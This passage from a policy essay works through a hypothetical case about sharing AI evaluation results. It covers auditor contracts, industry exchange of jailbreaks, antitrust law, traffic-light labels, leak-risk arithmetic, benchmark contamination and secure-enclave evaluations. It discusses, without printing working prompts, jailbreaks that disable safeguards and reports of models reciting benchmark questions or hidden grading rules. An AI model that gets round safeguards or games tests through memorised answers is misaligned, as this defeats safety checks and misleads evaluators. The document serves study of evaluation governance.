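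The choice of referee matters even more. A referee who depends on developers for work has the same worry as Ingrid about future invitations. An independent referee may still be too cautious, because people will blame the referee for an attack that follows publication but will probably never learn of a warning that the referee suppressed. It would help if both sides chose the referee before the tests and the referee published how many passages were decided in each side's favor.

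Another term would put the overall conclusion beyond Larkfield's veto:

> The Auditor may publish, without consent, whether the evidence supports each public claim Larkfield makes about Wren 4, and whether Larkfield's redactions affected this judgement.

Ingrid could then state before the launch that the evidence does not support Larkfield's claim about well-defended networks. She would not need to publish a prompt, a transcript or the new score. An attacker would learn a little, but much less than from her full report.

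The weakness is that nobody could check Ingrid's opinion. Larkfield might reply that she had misunderstood the tests, and readers would have to decide whom to trust without evidence. A developer can also avoid a bad conclusion by controlling which questions the evaluator may answer publicly. If Larkfield makes no public claim about well-defended networks, the term gives Ingrid nothing to contradict. Before the tests begin, she should insist on a list of questions and the right to publish an answer to each, even if the answer is that Larkfield did not let her find out.

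Finally, the contract could protect people who report a danger despite Larkfield's objections:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a serious danger to a public authority. Larkfield will not dismiss an employee, sue the Auditor or end this contract because of a report made in good faith.

The need for such a term is not new. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes an open letter in which 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. OpenAI has since changed its policy on raising concerns. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called the new version the most comprehensive among leading developers in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

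Even under a good policy, Larkfield can say that it dismissed an engineer for mishandling files, and the engineer then has to prove that the real reason was the report. The term also does not forbid Larkfield from waiting for the contract to expire and hiring a different auditor. And the public learns nothing from a report to an authority unless the authority acts on it.

Ingrid's firm is unlikely to get all of these terms. The right to publish a conclusion should be the last one it gives up, because Ingrid could use it even if Larkfield objected to every detail, and it would reveal the fewest of Larkfield's secrets. The referee would be the most useful addition, since Ingrid's conclusion would be more convincing if she could publish some of the evidence for it. A deadline is the easiest term for Larkfield to accept, but without a referee Larkfield could meet it by refusing.

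## Sharing results with other AI developers

Pell's contract may stop it from telling Orrery what it learned from Wren 4's tests, but Larkfield can tell Orrery directly. Larkfield may hesitate, because a rival can profit more from the report than any other reader can.

Orrery also has a good safety reason to want it. Developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text, so one style of prompt can switch off the safeguards of several models, as in the example of the pooled results. Orrery may also have underestimated what its model can do. If its tests have the fault that Ingrid found in Larkfield's, Orrery might not find out until customers are using the model.

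Information that helps Orrery test its model properly can also help it build a better one. Suppose Wren 4 became much better at hacking once Larkfield gave it a tool for keeping notes during long tasks. Orrery has four ideas for improving its own model on long tasks, including a tool like this. Each costs $5 million to try, and only the note-keeping tool works. If Orrery tried them in random order, it would on average need 2.5 attempts and spend $12.5 million. If it read Larkfield's report first, it would spend $5 million. The tool would also improve the model's ordinary programming, which customers pay for.

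A bare score is less useful, but Orrery can still use it to see how far behind it is. If Orrery learns that Larkfield's unreleased model solves five of the ten hardest tasks while its own solves two, it may cut its safety testing short to catch up.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some developers already exchange this kind of information. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published the three reporting tiers, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

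- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, such as an ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Larkfield's two safeguard weaknesses would belong in the first category and its hacking results in the last.

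In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models.

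The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. The Forum was still working to include other developers and was exploring what it could share with governments.

These are the Forum's own assessments, and it has not described any case in which one member fixed a weakness because another warned it. Its examples of what members shared concern jailbreaks and safeguards. The Forum has published no count of the evaluation results its members have exchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether any member has ever warned the others that its unreleased model had a dangerous new ability. That kind of warning might be the most valuable to receive, and it is also the kind a company has the most commercial reason to withhold.

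The terms on onward sharing are not public either. If Google sends Microsoft a jailbreak, outsiders do not know whether Microsoft may give it to a contractor or a government agency without asking Google, or whether Google can limit it to named people. They therefore cannot tell whether the agreement includes originator control.

The Forum has said more about how members may use what they receive. Its May brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, members may use the information to design safety evaluations or to create training data that fixes a known safety gap.

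### Need to know inside a rival company

Almost any result about Wren 4 would be relevant to someone at Orrery, so requiring only that "Orrery needs to know" would exclude few results. Homeland Security's old rule tied need to know to a particular person and job, and Nadia can ask Orrery to meet the same test.

Idris, who runs Orrery's safeguards team, needs the style of prompt that worked on Wren 4 and a few examples, but not Wren 4's scores. The engineer who runs Orrery's hacking tests needs a description of the fault in Larkfield's practice network, but not the prompts. Orrery's chief executive may have to delay a release, so she needs to know how serious the weakness is and how long a repair will take. Greta, who trains Orrery's next model, doesn't need any of this information yet.

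The Forum's list of permitted uses is closer to the "lawful government purpose" test for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which is looser. Greta could easily pass such a test, because making the next model safer is a safety purpose.

Under the 2004 directive, Idris would also decide whether Greta needed to know. It was reasonable to trust an official at another agency with that decision, because the official would not profit from getting it wrong. But Idris and Greta both work for Larkfield's competitor, and their bonuses may depend on that company's next model. Larkfield therefore has a stronger case for approving each new reader itself than most government originators had, provided that it answers requests quickly.

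### Keeping a warning out of product work

Even if only Idris reads the report, Orrery may still benefit commercially. That risk is low if the report describes a jailbreak. Idris may have to show the report to Greta, because some repairs require further training, but a list of prompts that made Wren 4 misbehave would not help her much to build a more capable model.

Larkfield's elicitation method is much harder to contain. Idris can use it for safety only by trying it on Orrery's model, and if it works, he will see that the model has become better at long tasks in general. He cannot forget this when a colleague asks which tools the next model should have, and even saying that he isn't allowed to discuss one of them would give the colleague a useful hint.

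Companies negotiating a merger with a competitor face a similar problem and often use a "clean team", a small group that reads the other side's confidential figures and takes no part in setting prices. Orrery could keep Larkfield's files in separate storage, log who opens them, and keep Idris off product work for six months. These measures would prevent most careless leaks. They would do less to stop a company that wanted to cheat, because Larkfield cannot see what Orrery does with the files, and Orrery's engineers might have thought of a note-keeping tool themselves. A start-up with 15 employees may not be able to form a clean team at all, since one person might do both Idris's job and Greta's.

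A go-between could avoid some of this. Nadia would give the method to a testing firm that both companies trust, and the firm would try it on Orrery's model and tell Idris only the score. Orrery would learn that its model was more dangerous than it had thought, which is enough to justify stronger safeguards or a later release, but not how the firm had brought out the ability. But the firm would need access to Orrery's unreleased model, and developers are reluctant to give such access. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they used only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

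### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Sending Idris a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices. The legal risk increases if the companies also agree that neither will release a model until both have repaired the weakness, because a court could regard this as an agreement to restrict output. Nadia should therefore leave launch dates, prices and customers out of her warning, and Larkfield should decide on any delay by itself.

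Developers may share less than the law allows because they are unsure what it forbids. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that company lawyers cannot quickly tell researchers what they may discuss with a competitor, partly because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, on how members responded to distillation, the training of one developer's model on the outputs of another's. He said they had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation of their models by foreign rivals, and had not discussed how to counter it.

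Both sources have an interest in an exemption, since the Forum's members would benefit from one and the article's writers contributed to a bill that would create one. But the example is persuasive, because the members held back even though stopping distillation would have made them money.

Cybersecurity had the same problem until the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from competition law. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that a stopgap measure kept this exemption in force only until 11 December, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

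The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, would create a similar exemption for serious AI risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons. Companies would have to exchange the information in good faith and exclusively for security, although the bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. A recipient would be exempt only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

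Orrery would then have its own reason to set up a clean team, because it would have to prove its good faith if someone sued it. But if Greta used the elicitation method anyway, Orrery would lose only its protection from competition law, and Larkfield would get no compensation under the bill.

The bill also covers agreements to delay developing or releasing AI, if the companies notify the Justice Department first. This has tied a fairly modest proposal on sharing information to a much more controversial one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Then in September the head of Anthropic called for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported the response of Andrew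 Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. He said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

Official guidance would not prevent private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The suit is not about warnings, but a cautious lawyer may now want to read every message Nadia sends to Orrery.

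ProMarket reasonably warns that a security coalition could become a front for a cartel, and suggests that companies ask the Justice Department to review their plans first. This would suit a standing agreement like the Forum's but not an urgent warning, because such reviews often take months, according to Just Security.

Some companies have decided not to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and that collective safety outweighed the need for an exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

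### Developers outside the agreement

As of August 2026, SpaceXAI was not a member of the Forum, and neither was any start-up. Small companies probably need warnings most because they have fewer staff to look for weaknesses. But each new member adds people who could leak a jailbreak or use a competitor's methods.

Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, need different information. Larkfield can fix a safeguard weakness in Wren 4 because customers use the model on Larkfield's computers. The maker of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. A jailbreak report is therefore of little use to that company after release. Before release, it needs to know that similar models have become good at hacking, so that it can test for the ability and perhaps keep the model private.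 But sharing this warning shows a competitor how far Larkfield has progressed.

Larkfield may not have much time to negotiate an agreement. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security. If negotiations take half a year, the other company may already have released its model.

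Larkfield also has good reasons not to send detailed results to some of these companies. US officials and developers accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models through distillation, and export law may restrict what Larkfield can send abroad. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that companies need clear guidance on export controls as well as competition law. The bird-flu researchers lost their exemption from export law by agreeing to keep their results confidential, so a private channel may not be legally safer than publishing. For these developers, the best option may be a short public notice that names the ability and recommends testing for it before release, without describing Larkfield's methods.

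### The Traffic Light Protocol

Larkfield does not have to invent its own markings for the messages it sends. Cybersecurity teams, including those at competing companies, use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The sender picks a label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely must get the sender's permission. Version 2.0, from 2022, has these options:

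| Label | Who may receive the message | What Larkfield might send |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Working prompts for an unrepaired weakness |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A description of the style of prompt |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | Settings that business customers should change |
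| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels | A notice that this type of weakness exists |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public pages of the Wren 4 report |

TLP:AMBER+STRICT closely resembles the SBU model, since both combine need to know with originator control. It also avoids two problems the government had. All users work from one published set of definitions, unlike the agencies that used "For Official Use Only", and a private company can apply the labels without an agency's approval. TLP:RED is stricter than ORCON, which lets recipients share a document within their own organisation.

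The labels control who may read a message but not what readers do with it. Idris could use a TLP:RED message to improve Orrery's product without breaking the protocol, as long as he showed the message to no one. Larkfield would need a separate agreement on use, like the Forum's list.

The protocol also has no penalties. A label is not a contract, and FIRST does not investigate or fine people who ignore one. Usually, the sender stops trusting the recipient and sends nothing more. This deters teams in cybersecurity, because a team that breaks the rules may miss the next warning it needs. It deters Orrery less, because Orrery might accept losing Larkfield's future warnings in return for a method that saves it $7.5 million.

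## What the originator can control after a copy is sent

Originator control may continue after Nadia sends Larkfield's file to Idris. But once the file is on his computer, he can make an exact copy in a second, and Larkfield won't see him do it.

### What perfect copying changes

This conclusion is too broad, because government files are digital too. Omar could easily forward Ruth's report to a hundred people. Originator control is a rule about what people may do with a document, and it works if they follow it. In the cryptography case, at least three companies and two governments apparently kept a secret for months, although anyone with the files could have copied them. People also broke the rules long before copying became easy. In 1982 the CIA complained about analysts who used its reports without permission, which an analyst can do by hand.

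Digital copying makes a breach larger and harder to undo. Copying the transcripts of 40 tests would have taken a dishonest employee hours alone with a photocopier in 1982, but now takes about a minute. The officials who showed the bird-flu papers to foreign experts could collect the paper copies afterwards. Larkfield can ask Idris to delete a file, but can't check that he has deleted every copy. Ruth's department has the same problem with the water report, so digital copying alone does not make AI evaluation results a special case.

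### The chance of a leak

A simple model shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose there are *n* copies, and each independently has probability *p* of leaking within a year. The chance that none leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Copies | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 23% |
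| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |

The values of *p* are illustrative, but they suggest that Nadia should care about who receives the report as well as how many people do, since 50 careful readers are about as risky as five careless ones. Keeping copies longer also adds risk. Five copies kept for two years carry the same risk as ten copies kept for one, which is 18 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent.

The formula's assumption that copies leak independently is doubtful. If all 50 copies are on one agency's server, a single break-in may expose every one of them. In the extreme case where the copies can only leak together, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent, the same as for one copy. If ten organisations hold five copies each, and each organisation's copies leak together, the chance is 18 per cent. In both cases the formula overstates the risk of 50 copies.

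It can also understate the risk. People may take less care with a document they think everyone already has, so *p* may rise with *n*. Some recipients will forward the file without permission, so *n* is larger than the number of names on Nadia's list.

### What outsiders can do with a leak

Someone who steals Ruth's report still has to find a plant with the same pump controller, and the plant's operators can disconnect it from the internet. Someone who obtained the bird-flu methods would have needed a laboratory and a lot of skill. But anyone with an account on Wren 4 can paste in a leaked prompt from pages 35–38 and see within a minute whether it works. They can then try it on Orrery's model with almost no effort, though it may fail there.

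Leaked software exploits are similar because they work immediately on any unpatched computer. Larkfield's elicitation method is harder to deal with because there is no patch for a tool that makes models better at long tasks. It will probably also work on some of next year's models.

A leak can also cause harm without revealing any method. Suppose a criminal group could make $1 million if an AI model can break into a certain payment system, but would have to spend $100,000 to find out. The group thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of success, so its expected return is only $50,000 and it doesn't try. Then someone leaks one sentence from Larkfield's files, saying that Wren 4 broke into a similar system. If the group now puts its chances at 50 per cent, its expected return is $500,000, and it will probably go ahead.

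Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain why they withheld the exact dates of their cryptography discoveries. One plausible reason is that a rival could use a date to work out which generation of models could make the discovery, and so whether its own model might too.

### Rediscovery and expiry dates

Outsiders may also find the result for themselves, and no restriction on copies can prevent this.

The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, have a private mailing list for security flaws so that they can prepare fixes before attackers learn of them. Linus Torvalds, the project's founder, wrote in May 2026 that a flood of AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). According to the project's new documentation, researchers using AI tend to find the same bugs, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware explains that people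 reporting a bug could not see what others had already sent to the private list, so secrecy added to the duplication. Torvalds concluded that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

That conclusion applies less strongly to Wren 4. Linux's code is public and researchers were searching it with the same tools, whereas repeating Larkfield's results before Wren 4 goes on sale requires a comparable model, which only a few companies have. But a few companies may be enough for someone to repeat them. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptography discoveries separately, though they did not say publicly whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so they presumably expect others to make similar discoveries.

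Originator control therefore gives Larkfield some time, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose three other developers have models as good as Wren 4, and each has a 3 per cent chance per month of finding the style of prompt that switches off Wren 4's safeguards. The chance that at least one of them finds it within six months is 42 per cent. Suppose open-weight models then catch up, so that 30 groups can look for it. After two more months, the chance rises to 91 per cent. Not every rediscovery is harmful, since another developer may only repair its own model, but by then Larkfield should assume that some of the people who know are not friendly.

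Rediscovery also changes the case for sharing. Suppose that five people hold copies, that each copy has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, and that the repair will take six months. The chance that somebody outside the group learns of the weakness before the repair, through either a leak or rediscovery, is 45 per cent. Larkfield could bring in five more people to help:

| Copies | Time to repair | Chance that an outsider learns of it first |
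|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months | 45% |
| 10 | 6 months | 48% |
| 10 | 3 months | 28% |

Larkfield loses very little if the extra people achieve nothing, and the risk falls by more than a third if they halve the repair time. A cautious company that considers only the risk of leaks would keep them out, leaving its customers exposed for longer.

To set an expiry date, Nadia should estimate when defenders will finish the repair and when outsiders will have a model as capable as Wren 4. If she expects the repair to come first, the restriction can end soon after it, as her table already provides for the two safeguard weaknesses. If she expects outsiders to catch up first, she should warn the people who need to protect themselves well before then, even if the warning reveals part of the secret.

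No fix exists for the prompts and tools on pages 22–25, so only the second estimate can help set their review date. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, they will match Wren 4 between July and October 2027. Nadia's review date for these pages, 1 March 2028, is much too late. She should hold the first review on 1 July 2027, or earlier if an open-weight model solves as many of the 40 tasks as Wren 4 does.

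The expiry date should first end Larkfield's right to refuse the prompts to other developers' safety teams and government defenders. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, Larkfield no longer has a good reason to refuse these readers, since attackers may soon have something equivalent. The review should not automatically end in publication, because a published prompt becomes more useful to criminals when they can use it on a model that nobody supervises. Larkfield can decide separately whether to release the prompts to the public.

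Secrecy about the cryptography findings has a more natural end point, when organisations have replaced the weak methods. Anthropic and OpenAI should reach that point in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The secret will still matter after that to anyone who has not switched, but it would be unwise to rely on it for the several years the companies originally allowed themselves.

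### Leaked test questions

A leak of the 16 unpublished tasks on pages 15–20 can do damage even if nobody misuses them. For example, an employee at Ingrid's firm might post one of the tasks on a programming forum to ask for help. If a developer then trains its next model on the post and the replies, the model's score on that task no longer measures its hacking skill.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four base models, which have had only general training on huge amounts of text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer.

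Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9 per cent. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85 to 69, which moved it from first to last among the four models. A model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, so ERNIE's real ability is probably between the two figures. HumanEval has been public for years, so the experiment shows what happens after questions leak, but not how often restricted questions leak.

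The same paper describes signs that hidden test material entered later training. Kimi K3.1, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, stated grading rules that nobody had given it in 23 per cent of its attempts at a set of computer tasks. Its predecessor never did this. One task was to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden test checked. Music textbooks give fairly standard ranges, so I would not put much weight on this example by itself.

 

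*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that a benchmark with restricted access can still enter training data indirectly, for instance through distillation. Larkfield could cause this itself by training Wren 5 on logs that include Wren 4's attempts at the tasks.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping a test private closes only one of five routes by which a model can get a score it has not earned. The other four are:

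- The model trained on the material from which someone wrote the question.
- It trained on later information that gives the answer away.
- It trained on so many similar questions that it can follow the pattern.
- It finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

If Larkfield based its hacking tasks on famous break-ins, Wren 4's training data may include detailed accounts of those break-ins. Nadia could then get a misleading score even if she controlled every copy and no task ever leaked.

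A spoiled test usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a team that knows its tasks have leaked may make the opposite error and dismiss a real jump in ability as memorisation. The team also has to write new tasks, which makes it harder to compare the next model with the last one. Ruth's department does not have this problem, because a leaked report on the pumps does not make the next inspection less accurate.

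### AI assistants as readers

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary of the Wren 4 transcripts and pastes it into an email to Ben. The summary has no marking, so Ben forwards it. If the transcripts are Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), so is the summary, but Ben, like a reader of Omar's paraphrase, cannot tell. AI assistants make this problem more common because people can ask for a summary of every document they receive.

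The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), issued on 30 March, covers the use of AI with CUI. Agency staff may not enter CUI into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that does not meet the standards for protecting it. The wording leaves it unclear whether an internet connection alone rules a system out. However, the notice also describes "one-way" systems, which take in outside information but do not pass on what users type, and calls them common in regulated settings. This suggests that the office did not mean to ban every connected system.

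The notice does not explain how a summary should keep the original's marking. It also binds only agencies, so Larkfield would need a contract to impose similar rules on Ingrid's firm or on Orrery.

Markings do not always stop people from using the wrong system. In the summer of 2025, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reportedly uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the documents carried the old marking "for official use only". The upload set off security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviewed whether the upload had exposed government information. According to MeriTalk, CISA replied that the acting director had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place". The monitoring seems to have worked better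 than the marking, but security alerts cannot recover a document after it has been uploaded.

Software can enforce a marking, though not always reliably. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels influence what its Copilot assistant can use and how Copilot labels new documents, but do not apply directly to users' prompts or Copilot's replies. Microsoft also warns that, without explicit rules, each team building an AI agent decides for itself whether a summary inherits its source's label.

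In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a policy meant to prevent this. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In a statement published by WFMD, Microsoft said that the users had written the emails themselves. The fault therefore probably exposed few secrets, but the policy failed for at least two weeks.

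A firmer method is to encrypt a file without granting the right to extract its text. Microsoft recommends this to customers who do not want Copilot to summarise stored files. The same restriction could also stop Ingrid from copying passages into her own analysis.

All of this applies to Ruth's report as well as Nadia's. Evaluation results have a further problem, because the company that runs the assistant may compete with Larkfield. If Ingrid pastes the unpublished tasks into an assistant made by Orrery, and Orrery trains on what users type, the tasks become training data for a model that they might later be used to test. Larkfield's contract should therefore list the assistants that recipients may use and forbid the companies behind them to keep the material or train on it. It should also require every summary to name the originator and repeat the restriction.

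### Reading without keeping a copy

Larkfield could show Idris the file without giving him a copy, in the way the DISPLAY ONLY marking allows for foreign officials. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries routinely use for this, including on-site document rooms, and escorts and background checks for visitors.

A room where visitors cannot use phones or laptops protects long documents well, because nobody can memorise nine transcripts of several thousand lines each. But Idris can memorise a two-sentence prompt and write it down on the train home, so the room gives it little protection.

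A secure room also makes an auditor's work harder. Ingrid may want to search all 40 transcripts for failed attempts to install software, so the room needs a computer with suitable tools. If Larkfield's staff escort her or log her searches, they may learn what she suspects before she has finished checking it. The room also needs staff, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack people with the time and experience to run safeguards like these.

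### Marked copies and expiring access

Larkfield can give each recipient a slightly different copy and record who received which. If a page appears online, Nadia can check her records to see whose copy it matches. Recipients who know this have good reason to be careful.

Tracing starts only after a leak, and it identifies only the copy that the leaked material came from. If a page came from Ana's copy, she may have leaked it, or someone may have stolen it from her computer, so Nadia should treat a match as a reason to investigate. Tracing also fails when someone describes the contents in their own words, and an AI summary can accidentally prevent tracing in the same way. The differences between copies must not affect anything that a reader needs to check, since Ingrid cannot repeat a test if the prompt in her copy has been altered.

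An account that expires, like Ingrid's, shortens the time in which a leak can happen. In the simple model, cutting five readers' access from a year to three months lowers the chance of a leak from 9.6 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

Expiring access works only if the readers keep nothing. A downloaded file stays on Ingrid's computer after her account closes, and so do her notes. Expiry can also harm the audit, because Ingrid can no longer go back to the evidence if Larkfield disputes her conclusion a year later. The referee in their contract could keep a sealed copy that either side can ask to have opened.

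### Computer-enforced originator control

Intelligence agencies have tried to build the originator's consent into their software. *ORCON Need-To-Know Access*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes a technical specification for documents marked ORCON. Each document has machine-readable tags, and each user has recorded attributes, such as the agency that employs them. When a user tries to open a document, the software compares the tags with the user's attributes, and it allows access only if the originator has already granted it.

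The office wanted to stop local systems from interpreting the rules differently. The specification also covers non-person entities, such as programs, so an AI assistant would need the originator's permission just as an analyst does.

A system like this would help with the CIA's 1982 complaint, because an analyst who forgot to ask for permission could not open or pass on the original file. But the system would not stop an analyst with legitimate access from retelling the contents. It also works only on computers that apply the specification, which depends on four other specifications. Intelligence agencies have a central office that can require them to use the same tags, but Larkfield, Pell and Orrery have no such office.

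Larkfield could get part of the benefit by keeping the files on its own system and making every recipient log in there. But it could not use any access rule to determine whether Idris is reading about the note-keeping tool to test Orrery's model or to improve it.

### Answering questions without releasing the data

Larkfield would have no copy to worry about if recipients could get their answers without receiving the data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a real trial of this idea at Google. Outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and Google could not see their questions.

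The trial used a secure enclave, which is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software that is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. Google and the evaluator each submit their code, and both must approve it before it can run. They also agree who will receive the result.
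2. Each checks the fingerprint, to make sure that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. Google sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the approved code and releases only the agreed result. The parties then shut it down.

AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used questions from a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

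The 2026 trial was a large step beyond a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used an old public model and five rows of public biology data in place of real secrets. People took just over 28 minutes to agree on one computation and run it, and the computers needed 71 seconds of that. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the 2026 trial.

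The protection in the 2026 trial was also incomplete. Google could not remove all of its private code from the software that runs Gemini, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, although much less than if it had sent Google the questions. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, but the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

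The enclave protected the questions and the weights, but not the findings. AVERI's staff received the model's answers and graded them. If an answer had contained working instructions for a weapon, AVERI would have held it as an ordinary file that someone could copy or leak.

Larkfield could still use an enclave for some of its problems. For example, an enclave could replace the go-between that would try Larkfield's elicitation method on Orrery's unreleased model. The enclave could hold both the method and the model and give Orrery only the score, so Orrery would not have to hand its model to a testing firm.

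Ingrid could submit a short program that counts how many of Wren 4's nine failures include a blocked attempt to install software. The answer, six, would be enough for her to challenge Larkfield's claim without holding a transcript. But she would have to suspect the fault before she could ask about it, and she discovered it by reading transcripts. A long series of narrow questions could also reveal most of a transcript, so someone has to refuse some of them. That should be the referee, because Larkfield could block the questions most likely to embarrass it.
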